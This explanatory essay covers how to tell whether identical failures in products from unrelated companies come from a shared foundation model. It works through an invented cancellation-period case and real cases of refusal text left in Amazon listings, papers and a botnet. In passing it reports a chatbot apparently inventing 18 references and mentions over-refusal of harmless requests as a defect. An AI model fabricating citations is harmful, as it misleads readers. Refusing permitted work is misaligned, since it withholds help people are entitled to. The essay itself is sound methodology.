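# Identical failures in products built on the same AI model

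## What shared failures across companies could show

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt or call to build products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that training one is so expensive that the cost pays off only over many uses. As a result, otherwise unrelated companies often build products on the same model. A shared failure occurs when products from two or more of these companies fail in the same way. The model is an obvious possible cause, but an investigator, auditor or journalist still has to work out whether it produced the failure or whether something else the products have in common did.

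In an invented case, a furniture retailer, a mobile phone company and a chain of gyms in the same country each run a customer assistant on their website. Last year the country's parliament lengthened the period for cancelling an online purchase from 14 days to 30, but all three assistants still tell customers it is 14. The companies have different owners and software teams, and the only common factor a reporter can find is that all three pay for access to the same model. Did the model cause the wrong answer?

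### The path of one message

The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it. The furniture retailer is a deployer, a company that offers a product to users. Its software sends text to the model and receives the answer through an API (application programming interface). The integration is everything that the deployer or its vendor adds around the model.

Suppose a customer types, "I ordered a sofa on your website three weeks ago. Can I still cancel?" The right answer is yes. Before sending the question to a model, the retailer's software attaches the system prompt, standing instructions that customers normally never see. If an employee copied the 14-day rule into those instructions two years ago, the error is there before any model runs. Many products then add retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and pastes passages that seem relevant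 into the text. This step can bring in an outdated help page, or a correct page about the wrong thing, such as purchases in the shop.

The bundle now travels through the API to the provider's serving layer, the hardware, software and settings that run the model. The provider can change a good deal here without the deployer doing anything. The model name that the retailer's software requests may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model). *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, also lists routing, safety filters, tool policies and the retirement of old versions as outside the user's direct control. OpenAI says its GPT-5 system routes conversations in real time based on their type, their complexity, the tools they need and the user's apparent intent. Two deployers who request the same name may therefore get answers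 from different weights.

The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to compute its answer. If "14 days" appeared next to "cancel" in far more of the training text than "30 days" did, the model can output the old 14-day rule even when neither the prompt nor the documents mention a cancellation period. People who blame "the model" usually mean the weights.

Before the answer reaches the customer, it passes through guardrails, which are filters or checks that block or change unwanted outputs (some also screen the customer's incoming message). A guardrail can miss a wrong answer or create one, for example by replacing a correct reply with a stock sentence that refers the customer to last year's terms. Some deployers then add human review, where an employee approves drafts before they go out, but an employee who remembers only the old rule will approve a draft that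 states it.

So a single wrong answer could come from an error in any of these places, and even tracing it to a source may not show which layer failed. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, describes a case from May 2024 in which Google's AI search recommended glue for making pizza. A journalist traced the advice to one Reddit post written over ten years before. Washington reads the episode as a sign of how fragile foundation models are. But a search product can also fetch web pages when a user asks a question. From the post alone, we can't tell whether it shaped the model's weights during training or was retrieved and given to a model that merely repeated it.

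### Natural experiments, agreement and difference

The reporter's evidence looks like a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for events or processes outside a researcher's control that divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. One of its examples is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, before and after the change, with trends in England, which had no such policy. The comparison works provided the groups are otherwise similar.

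The three assistants fall short of this in two ways. All three run the model, so the reporter has no comparison group, as England was for Scotland. The model also wasn't assigned at random. Companies pick a model for its price, for its command of a language, or because their software vendor already supports it, and companies that share one of these reasons may be alike in other ways. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of the method in public health, describes this problem as selective exposure, in which the exposed differ from the unexposed in ways associated with better or worse outcomes. For an assignment to count as good as random, *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* requires that whatever determined it be independent of all other causes of the outcome, including unmeasured ones. The paper treats this as a matter of degree because it is nearly impossible to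 prove.

A confounder is a factor that accompanies the shared model and could itself cause the shared failure. If one vendor sold all three companies their assistants, supplying both the model and an old help page, the vendor's package is a confounder. The model and the false answer would then occur together even if the model didn't cause the error.

In the nineteenth century, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described how comparisons of this kind can identify a cause. His method of agreement looks for the one circumstance shared by all the cases in which an effect occurs. The furniture assistant and the gym assistant use the same model with different system prompts and documents, and both produce the false answer. Neither company's prompt or documents can be the cause, because the other company's assistant gave the same answer without them, which leaves the model.

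The method of agreement identifies the model as the cause only if the model is the only relevant thing the products share. Mill thought that one can seldom be sure of this. It is plainly untrue in the reporter's case. The reporter counted the three failures as the same because all three assistants got the same question wrong, so the cases share a question as well as a model, and the question may be the cause.

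Agreement between cases can also mislead because, as Mill observes in a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, one effect can have several independent causes. The furniture assistant might have got its error from its documents and the gym assistant from its prompt, with the model playing no part in either. With only two cases, he thought, agreement gives at most a slight probability in favour of the common factor. More cases help only if they differ from the earlier ones in something that could matter. For example, twenty more shop assistants from the same vendor add almost nothing, but a single hospital assistant that an in-house team built from scratch adds a lot if it also says 14 days. Even a long and varied series shows only that the common factor is either the cause or another effect of the same cause.

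Mill's method of difference compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it does not, when the two differ in only one circumstance. Suppose the retailer's assistant answers "14 days" with model A and "30 days" with another model, while the prompt, documents and settings stay the same. Then model A is the cause of the 14-day answer or an indispensable part of the cause. Two cases are enough, even though the same false answer may have other causes elsewhere. But the method relies on the strict assumption that the two cases match in every other respect that could affect the result. Mill thought that nature hardly ever supplies such a pair, but that experimenters can make one by starting from a known state and quickly changing one part of it.

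Unrelated companies hardly ever provide such a pair either. A competitor that uses a different model and answers correctly will normally also have its own prompt, documents and staff.

### What "the model caused it" means

Following the method of difference, causation can be defined by what happens when someone replaces the model and holds the rest fixed. The model caused the failure if the failure then disappears or becomes rarer. Philosophers call this an interventionist account of causation. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a barometer to explain why such an account is needed. A low reading is evidence that a storm is coming, because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm.

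The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting as opposed to seeing. In that notation the effect of the model on the failure is a difference between two probabilities:

P(failure | do(model = M), B) − P(failure | do(model = N), B)

M is the suspected model, N is its replacement, and B is the background, which consists of the prompt, documents and questions. If the retailer's assistant gets 90 of 100 cancellation questions wrong with M and 15 of 100 with N, the estimated effect is 75 percentage points. The result depends on both N and B, so "the model caused it" always means that using M rather than N caused it in this product. If N has the same outdated rule in its weights, the difference is close to zero, even though M's weights do produce the false answer.

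A swap also has to be clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists four conditions for an intervention, which come to this for a model:

- The swap alone settles which model answers. A router that keeps sending some questions to the old model breaks this condition.
- The swap has no path of its own to the failure. A new provider may bring a new safety filter, and the filter may be what removes the wrong answer.
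- Nothing that prompted the swap affects the failure by another path. A retailer that changes models after a flood of complaints has probably rewritten its help pages in the same week.
- The other causes of the failure keep the values they had.

Even a clean result leaves room for three different claims about the model, which people often confuse in public arguments about blame. A sufficient cause produces the failure regardless of other conditions. The model would be one if it answered 14 days under every prompt and with every set of documents, including a page that states the new law. A necessary cause is one without which the failure would not have happened, though it may not be enough on its own. Suppose the false answer appears only when this model is given an outdated help page, so that another model answers 30 days despite the page, and this model answers 30 days when the page is current.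 Then both the model and the page are necessary to the failure in these products. A contributing cause raises the rate of failure but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The model would be one if it got 12 in 100 of these questions wrong and its replacement got 4 wrong.

Swapping the model can show that the original model was necessary for the failure or contributed to it. To show that it was sufficient, an investigator has to keep the model and vary everything else. A swap can also hide a sufficient cause. If the old rule is in both the weights and the help page, a new model may get the 14 days from the page, and the old model will seem not to have caused the failure.

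### Four explanations to test

Four explanations compete for the three assistants' false answer.

| Explanation | How it would produce "14 days" | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A defect of this model | Training left this model with the old rule, while comparable models have the new one | Another model in the same product says 30; products on this model with quite different integrations say 14 |
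| A weakness of language models in general | Text about the old rule far outnumbers text about the new one, so most models reproduce it | Products on other providers' models say 14 too |
| A shared integration | All three companies use a prompt, help page or tool from before the change in the law | Products on this model without the shared part say 30; a new model in the old integration still says 14 |
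| A hard or ambiguous task | The new law leaves some orders under the old period, and the question does not say which kind of order it was | Other models and human staff also go wrong; a more precise question removes the error |

A general weakness deserves more attention as an explanation than it usually gets. Washington describes a case very like the invented one, in which someone asks about the latest version of a law and receives the older version because it appears more often in the training data. Any provider that trains on similar text could have the same error. Systems can also share failures without sharing a model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which covers systems from companies including Amazon, Baidu and Google, found that a user whom one system failed was significantly more likely to be failed by all the others.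 We would expect this result from either a general weakness or a hard task.

A defect found in one model may come from an earlier model that it was built on. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 3,859 applications and the 2,975 models that they used directly. Of those models, 2,059 appeared in only one application, but many models are further-trained versions of earlier ones. When the study traced these lines of descent through a wider set of 109,211 models, about 90% went back to 161 originals. If two models with different names inherited the same defect from a common ancestor, comparing them would make it look like a weakness of language models in general.

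More than one explanation can be true. An outdated page and a model that follows pages too readily may both contribute to the same failure, so the investigator often has to estimate how much each mattered.

The likelihood ratio compares two explanations by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose a defect in the model would make three matching wrong answers 80% probable, and a shared help page would make them equally probable. The ratio is then 1, so the three answers give no reason to prefer either explanation.

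Now the reporter finds a fourth company that runs the same model without the vendor's help page, and its assistant says 30 days. Suppose that answer had a 10% chance if the model defect were the cause and a 70% chance if the shared page were. A reporter who began at even odds between these two explanations should now favour the page by 7 to 1, a probability of about 88%. These percentages are invented, and in real cases they will be rough guesses, but the arithmetic shows why it helps to look for a product where the explanations predict different answers before collecting more screenshots from the first three.

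## Collecting the cases and deciding which failures match

A product like the fourth company's seldom turns up by chance, so the reporter has to collect cases more widely. Several kinds of records contain them, but people compiled those records for other purposes and often didn't note which model a product ran on.

### Where cases come from

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), this database and the similar AIAAIC repository each hold hundreds of incidents and draw mainly on news and trade media. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide separates the developer, who built, trained or supplied the system, from the deployer, who selected or operated it. This lets readers look for one developer behind several deployers. But if the gym bought its assistant from a vendor that used a provider's model,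 both the vendor and the provider count as developers under the guide's description.

The guide also has a field for the systems involved, where editors enter a product or model "when known". Often it isn't known, and the database has a page of incidents filed under *Unknown generative AI tools*. A news story about the gym's chatbot will name the gym and may name the model, but will rarely give the snapshot.

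The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar service, the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds cases in the news as they appear. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) summarises what the monitor records: the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country, a description and a link to a news article. The list does not include the underlying model. The link is probably the most useful item for the reporter, because the original article may contain a screenshot or the customer's exact question.

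Researchers and users send flaw reports to a provider or a coordinating body when they notice a problem, sometimes before it has harmed anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most collect only the model's name, or leave further details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through the provider's website, the API or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish these reports or share them with competitors, so outsiders may never see them.

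Incidents must meet a high threshold to enter regulators' files. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of an advanced model that causes death or injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. A wrong cancellation period would probably not meet either definition, so its absence from those files is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

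Court files cover few cases but can give more detail than any of these, because a court can order a company to hand over its prompts and logs. An audit covers only what the auditor chose to test, but a good one gives the date, the exact questions and the answers that were right, which news reports nearly always leave out.

Some gaps will remain however hard the reporter looks. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable. A case list therefore needs to allow "unknown" as an entry for the model. Filling the blanks with the most popular model would create the pattern the reporter is testing for.

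### Incidents, issues and variants

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how the AI Incident Database sorts submissions. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. An issue is an alleged harm that hasn't yet happened or been detected.

If a customer keeps an unwanted sofa because the furniture retailer's assistant wrongly told her it was too late to cancel, that is an incident. If the reporter then asks the gym's assistant the same question and gets the same wrong answer, the answer is at most an issue because nobody has lost anything. A search limited to incidents would miss the gym assistant's answer, although it is equally good evidence about the model.

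In the AI Incident Database, a variant is an incident that has the same causative factors as a known one, produces similar harms and involves the same intelligent systems. The editors wanted the category to save labour. McGregor and colleagues give the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If every misidentification of a Palestinian were reported, the editors couldn't investigate each as a new incident, so they would file the later ones as variants of the first. This example involves one operator running one system in one kind of place, so it leaves open whether the same failure at another deployer would also be a variant.

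Whether the gym's answer is a variant of the furniture retailer's depends on what counts as the system. It can be a variant if the system is the model, but the two answers are separate incidents if the system is the whole product, including its prompt and documents. McGregor and colleagues extend the idea of a variant to models such as GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produce thousands of unreported incidents, and would collect these under the first incident with similar factors. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which deals with linking new reports to existing incidents automatically, describes a variant more loosely, as an event with similar causes, harms and system-level characteristics, so the gym's answer would qualify more easily.

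A more serious problem with both versions is that they make the cause part of the definition, even though the cause is what the reporter is trying to find out. Anyone who files the gym's answer as a variant has already decided that it happened for the same reason as the retailer's. It's safer to give each deployer its own record, describe only what the product did, and note separately how closely it resembles the others. Sidhu and colleagues propose a similar reporting template, with a description field for observable behaviour only and a separate part of the form for suspected causes.

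### A rule for matching

Resemblance is a matter of degree, so a matching rule needs levels. Three are enough for most investigations:

- **Identical wording:** the products output the same sentence, or very nearly, including any oddities in it.
- **Identical false content:** the wording differs, but the products make the same specific false claim.
- **Same broad category:** the products go wrong in the same general way, for example by giving bad legal advice.

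The reporter should note the narrowest level at which each pair of cases matches. The furniture, phone and gym assistants match on false content, because all three give 14 days but word it differently.

A narrow match is stronger evidence of a common source because it's less likely to arise without one. Suppose two assistants both tell customers to file "Form C-12" before cancelling, and no such form exists. Using illustrative figures throughout, the probability of this match might be 40% if a defect in the shared model produces the invented form and 0.1% if the assistants went wrong for unrelated reasons, a likelihood ratio of 400. If the reporter knows only that both assistants "gave bad advice", the probability might be 60% with a defect in the shared model and 30% without one, a ratio of 2, because many assistants give bad advice about something.

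Suppose the reporter initially thinks unrelated errors are 20 times as likely as a model defect. The invented form would reverse those odds to 20 to 1 in favour of a defect, a probability of about 95%. The bad advice alone would still leave the odds at 10 to 1 against a defect, a probability of about 9%.

However, the ratio of 400 compares a model defect only with unrelated errors. A vendor's help page that mentions Form C-12 would produce the match just as easily as the model would. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both companies use such a page if the model isn't at fault. The probability of the match without a model defect is then 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%, and the ratio drops from 400 to about 19. So a very specific match is good evidence of a common source, but much weaker evidence that the source is the model.

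A precise detail can still be weak evidence of a common cause. Because "14 days" was the old legal period, it could easily have reached three assistants by three different routes, whereas an invented form could hardly have done so. Identical wording can be weak evidence too, because two companies may have copied a sentence from the same government leaflet. Different wording is only weak evidence against a common cause, because a model can phrase the same answer differently each time and the deployer's system prompt may change its tone.

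The reporter should write down the rule for what counts as a match before reading the cases. Otherwise, they may be tempted to compare everything and report whatever happens to match. If the reporter compares 200 separate statements from two assistants, and each has a 0.1% chance of matching by accident, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. It also helps if whoever does the matching doesn't know which product runs which model.

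### How the collection misleads

Even with a good rule, the way cases are collected can create a misleading pattern. One common method is to search for a known phrase, as people did when they found chatbot refusals in Amazon product listings. Every case found this way contains the phrase because the search required it. If the phrase is typical of one provider's models, the search misses products built on other providers' models that fail in the same way but with different wording, so the first provider looks like the only one with the problem.

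Popular models also produce more incidents of every kind because more people use them. A country might have 1,000 shop assistants, 20 of which newspapers have caught giving the old cancellation period.

| Model | Shops using it | Reported failures | Share of reported failures | Failures per 100 shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 12 | 60% | 1.7 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 20% | 2.0 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 20% | 4.0 |

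Shops using model A failed least often, and shops using model C failed more than twice as often. Model A's shops still accounted for 60% of the failures, three times as many as either competitor's, because more shops used model A. A newspaper could truthfully print the 60% figure, but it would be leaving out the denominator, the number of shops on each model. The number of customers who asked about cancellation would be a better denominator, since a busy assistant has more chances to go wrong and more people to complain about it.

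Market share also affects how surprising it is that all three companies in the reporter's case pay for the same model. If that model has 70% of the market, three companies picked at random would all be using it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If it has 10%, they would all be using it one time in a thousand.

Published counts rarely come with a denominator of this kind. Among incidents involving the ten most often reported developers, an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* linked 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT launched publicly in November 2022. Growth in use could explain that rise even if the product had become no more likely to fail. The tracker also listed the developer as unknown for almost half of all reported incidents, so its counts by developer are incomplete.

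People also don't file reports when an assistant correctly says 30 days, as the fourth company's did. The only way to collect more correct answers is to put the question to products chosen without regard to complaints.

Ten articles may all be based on one screenshot, so the reporter should count incidents rather than articles. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, describes how the database groups all reports of one incident under a single number. It also observes that the most-reported incidents are typically more damaging or more sensational, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how often something happens.

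It's harder to say whether the same failure at three companies is one incident or three. Sidhu and colleagues describe how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments as an open problem. When the question is what caused the failure, it makes sense to count independently built integrations, so three companies using the same vendor's package count roughly as one.

### Who holds the decisive records

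Public sources will usually leave gaps, and the companies that could fill them each hold different records. The provider can see requests from many customers, and can know which snapshot answered each one and whether its own safety filter intervened. It is therefore the best placed to check whether the same false answer is appearing across deployers, if it has kept the data and its privacy terms allow the search. The deployer knows its own system prompt, documents and guardrails, and can know what finally appeared on the customer's screen, but it can't see any other deployer's configuration. A vendor that serves all three companies might be able to see all three configurations, so it is worth asking early.

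Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about incidents in general. Signs of an incident are scattered among cloud companies, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output, and no single organisation can see them all. An incident may have occurred even if the provider hasn't reported one. They cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them.

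*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that every incident report give the exact version of the model and of the system around it. It also recommends that developers and deployers keep a change log for each new model version, to help investigators see whether a recent update introduced the problem. In the cancellation case, a log showing that all three assistants began to say "14 days" on the day the provider changed snapshots would be far better evidence than three more screenshots.

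Current reporting templates ask for only some of these details. Perset and colleagues set out a common framework for the OECD with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The name and version of the "AI system(s)/product(s)" are optional, as is the single field for developer and deployer. The person reporting can tick a box to say that the incident is linked to the AI model and explain how, but there is no separate field for the model's identity. Someone could fill in the whole form about the gym's assistant, including its brand name and version, without mentioning the model it is built on.

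The European Commission has published a draft template for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission identifies the specific product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. None of these necessarily reveals the foundation model. The Commission has a separate template for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates that template to 4 November 2025. The model's own provider files this report, so the model's identity shouldn't be in doubt.

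The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose comes closest to what the reporter needs. It requires the model's name and version, and the person reporting can repeat these fields for every system that may have contributed. An optional field covers the deployment configuration, including connections to outside tools and APIs. If furniture retailers and gyms filled in every field, an investigator could sort cases by model and by integration. But the template is a proposal, and a customer or journalist who submits a report will often not know the version.

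Flaws that transfer between systems are also harder to report, because several companies need to hear about them and the person who finds one usually has to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to replace these forms with a single submission. It produces a machine-readable report that the finder can download or send to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. When the report names a model, the software identifies the relevant recipients. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm, following *In-house evaluation is not enough* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

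Wide use of such a system would make it easier to learn that two providers had received the same complaint. It could also put one person's report into five databases, where someone counting carelessly would record it as five cases. The system doesn't yet cover the reporter's situation very well, because Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), shared training data or dependence on another company's API.

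## Refusal text left in product listings, papers and bot accounts

A refusal is an answer in which a chatbot declines a request, usually with an apology and a reason. Since 2023, people have found refusals in product names, scientific papers and social media posts. Most of the sellers and authors had no visible connection with one another, yet the wording often matched almost exactly, which is the narrowest level of the matching rule. Some of the texts named the provider, OpenAI. Most of this evidence points to what people did with the model's answers rather than to a fault in the model.

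### Product names on Amazon

In January 2024 Amazon was offering a chest of drawers called "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy". Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found the same notice in listings for an outdoor sofa and a bicycle bag with a simple search. The reasons for refusal were different in other listings. The reason in a listing for a piece of hose was that the task required "trademarked brand names", and in one for a recliner it was that the request "encourages unethical behavior".

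The sellers' other goods had little in common. FOPEAS, which sold the chest of drawers, also stocked boat compasses, corn cob strippers and pelvic floor strengtheners. Another seller stocked outdoor gas converters and light meters for dentists. Tangermann thought many of the sellers were reselling other manufacturers' products.

Amazon told Tangermann's magazine, Futurism, that it requires accurate listings from sellers, had removed these ones and was improving its systems. OpenAI had not replied to questions by the time Business Insider published *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024). ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* describes similar titles on eBay too, including one from a seller with 360,000 listings.

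The AI Incident Database's *Proliferation of Products on Amazon Titled with ChatGPT Error Messages* groups five press reports as one incident. It lists OpenAI and ChatGPT as the alleged developers, the Amazon sellers as deployers, and the main cause as "Human". The OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* also attributes the listings to misuse or a failure to review the text. Software made both judgements, so their agreement doesn't mean that two separate investigations reached the same conclusion.

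### Chatbot phrases in scholarly papers

In *Academ-AI*, Glynn (2024) collected scholarly publications that contain phrases typical of chatbots but do not declare that one was used. The first version of the study covers 500 examples, and a later version covers 768. About one in five of the 500 were published by a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text.

Only a minority of the 500 papers contain anything like a refusal. About 8.6% contain a statement that the writer is a language model, and 8.6% contain a warning that the chatbot lacks access to some data. In 13.8%, the text addresses a "you", apparently the person who typed the prompt. Another 58 papers, or 11.6%, contain the words "Regenerate response". This was the label of a button in early releases of ChatGPT, and the authors seem to have copied it along with the answer.

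Publishers had acted on 15 of the articles. They retracted six, formally corrected five and changed five without publishing a notice (one article was both silently changed and formally corrected). Formal action took a median of 104 days, and only one of the five formal corrections made the article comply with the publisher's policy on declaring AI use.

A paper in *PLOS ONE* was retracted after the words "Regenerate response" turned up in its reference list. They prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. Glynn thinks the chatbot probably invented them. That would be a real failure of the model, and it might have gone unnoticed if the authors had copied the text more carefully.

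Visible phrases of this kind are very rare in research articles. In March 2024 the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) searched for three of them in articles published after November 2022. It found 19 hits, but 15 were in articles about ChatGPT or AI, which left four suspicious ones among nearly 5.7 million articles.

Chatbot use was much more common. In *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) examined 19,000 introductions published in ten journals in 2023 and early 2024. They estimated that 1 to 3% had been written or significantly edited with ChatGPT. If the lower figure held for all 5.7 million articles, about 57,000 would have had such an introduction, and the three phrases would have identified four of them.

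### A botnet found through its refusals

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts and checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand. About 76% of the sampled accounts probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. The rest looked like bots, which are accounts run at least partly by software.

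During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the suspected bots kept linking to the same three websites, which imitated news outlets. They found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the three and named them the fox8 botnet, after one of the sites. The accounts followed one another in a dense cluster and posted stolen photographs. The three web addresses were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023 and led to the same IP address. Yang and Menczer write of a single operator, so the 1,140 accounts count as roughly one independent integration.

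The accounts' recent posts included 1,205 that exposed them as bots. Yang and Menczer attributed 81.3% of these posts to instructions to write harmful, hateful or negative content, which OpenAI's rules forbid. Another 12.3% came from requests beyond the model's abilities, such as browsing Twitter, and 4.1% from other forbidden requests, such as investment advice. These percentages don't represent the botnet's output as a whole, because malicious instructions are more likely than harmless ones to produce a refusal.

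### Whether the phrases have become rarer

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of refusal phrases that covers 2025 and 2026. The existing lists have grown. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, had 77 items on its list in March 2024, well below Glynn's later totals. But such lists only get longer, and they grow faster when more people search. Yang and Menczer's search is also hard to repeat because Twitter stopped giving researchers free access to its data.

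The closest evidence is about single words that chatbots overuse. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that "delve" and similar words spiked in 2024 and then declined. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that such papers became the majority during 2025. Yet in those papers, the rate of words typical of chatbots fell from 3.5 times the background level in early 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026.

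Refusal phrases may well have followed the same pattern, with fewer of them in each batch of AI text but far more AI text overall, so the total could have risen or fallen.

A fall in leftover refusals wouldn't show that people had started reading what they publish. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* suggests that authors learned to avoid the suspicious words or that newer models stopped producing them. Filters could also reduce the number of refusals that get published. ChannelX thought that Amazon was already filtering out similar titles, and Yang and Menczer expected bot operators to add simple keyword filters. Glynn says that light proofreading is enough to remove the telltale phrase from a paper but may leave invented references in place.

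### Whether a chatbot wrote the text, and which one

A refusal phrase is good evidence that a chatbot produced the words around it, since a furniture seller, for example, has no reason to write "as an AI language model". The main exception is quotation, which explains most of The Scholarly Kitchen's hits and probably most of the accounts in Yang and Menczer's sample. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) reports a similar problem in a search for declarations of AI use, where many of the passages that matched its keywords were about AI in experiments rather than in writing. The context usually shows whether a refusal phrase is a quotation. One in a product name, for instance, is unlikely to be.

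A refusal phrase is better evidence that a chatbot wrote a text than of which chatbot wrote it, even when the phrase names a company. In December 2023, The Hindu reported, a user of X (formerly Twitter) posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, declining a question by citing "OpenAI's use case policy". xAI competes with OpenAI, and other users asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code.

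Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied on 9 December in a post that the news site Daily Dot reproduced. He wrote that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some of it up while training Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare, said future versions wouldn't have it, and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

On this account, the phrase spreads from one company's model to another's through training data. ChatGPT refuses a request and cites OpenAI's policy. Someone puts the refusal online, perhaps as a joke or as the product name in a listing for a recliner, and another company collects the page as training data. That company's model learns that a mention of OpenAI's policy often follows an apology, and begins to output the same words.

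Babuschkin had an obvious interest in calling this an accident, and according to Daily Dot many people didn't believe him. But Grok would have given the same refusal in OpenAI's name if xAI had deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

Some invented figures show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a reporter thinks a seller is equally likely to have used OpenAI's model or a competitor's. OpenAI's model cites OpenAI's policy in one answer in 1,000, and the competitor's does so in one in 50,000. The likelihood ratio is 50, so if a title cites the policy, the probability that the seller used OpenAI's model is about 98%. If the competitor's model was trained on more of ChatGPT's refusals and cites the policy in one answer in 5,000, the ratio drops to 5 and the probability to about 83%.

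The phrase "Regenerate response" is better evidence of ChatGPT use than any text a model wrote, because it comes from ChatGPT's own web page. It doesn't identify which model snapshot the page was using, and authors' explanations can conflict with it. Four of the 11 formal notices in Glynn's collection name ChatGPT, but the *PLOS ONE* notice repeats the authors' claim that they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant. Technical fingerprinting can sometimes narrow down the model further.

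### Whether the model was at fault

Refusal text is poor evidence that the model was defective, because the refusal may have been correct. A case report in *Radiology Case Reports* about a four-month-old patient included a chatbot's apology that it had no access to "patient-specific data", which was presumably true. If fox8's operator asked for hateful posts, ChatGPT was right to decline, and the seller of the hose may have asked for a title full of other companies' trademarks.

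Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. Refusing a harmless request is a defect, usually called over-refusal, and naming a recliner seems harmless. But the seller may have asked for something else, such as a fake review. Only the prompt could show which, and none of the reports includes it. The fox8 figures have the same weakness, because Yang and Menczer had the refusals but not the operator's instructions. If ChatGPT wrongly treated a harmless instruction as hateful, the resulting post was probably counted in the 81.3%.

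A single refusal found online is also little evidence of how often a model refuses, because there are so many listings. Suppose a seller generates 360,000 titles and posts them without reading them. A model that refuses one request in 100,000 would leave three or four refusals online, and a model that refuses ten times as often would leave about 36. A reporter who finds one refusal can't tell which model the seller used.

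### Publishing without reading

The sellers, the authors and the botnet's operator all seem to have had a chatbot generate text, pasted it into place themselves or with software, and published it without reading it properly. ChannelX describes sellers who generate thousands of titles and descriptions and put them all online without catching the errors. The full name of the chest of drawers ended in "users-Brown", which suggests that software had added the colour to whatever was in the name field.

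This workflow is a confounder, since people who want a lot of text with little effort are especially likely to use a chatbot. Fortunately, the two explanations predict different things. If faulty refusals were the main problem, the text that slips through should consist mostly of refusals. If the main problem is that nobody reads the text, other kinds of leftovers should slip through as well, and they do:

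| Published text | Where it appeared | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Regenerate response" | 58 scholarly papers | A button label, which no model wrote |
| "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic" | A paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* | An answer in which the chatbot did what the author asked |
| "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]" | An Amazon listing for six outdoor chairs | A template whose blanks nobody filled in |
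| An apology for being unable to work "without the initial input" | The name of a product on Amazon | A request that left out the product's details |

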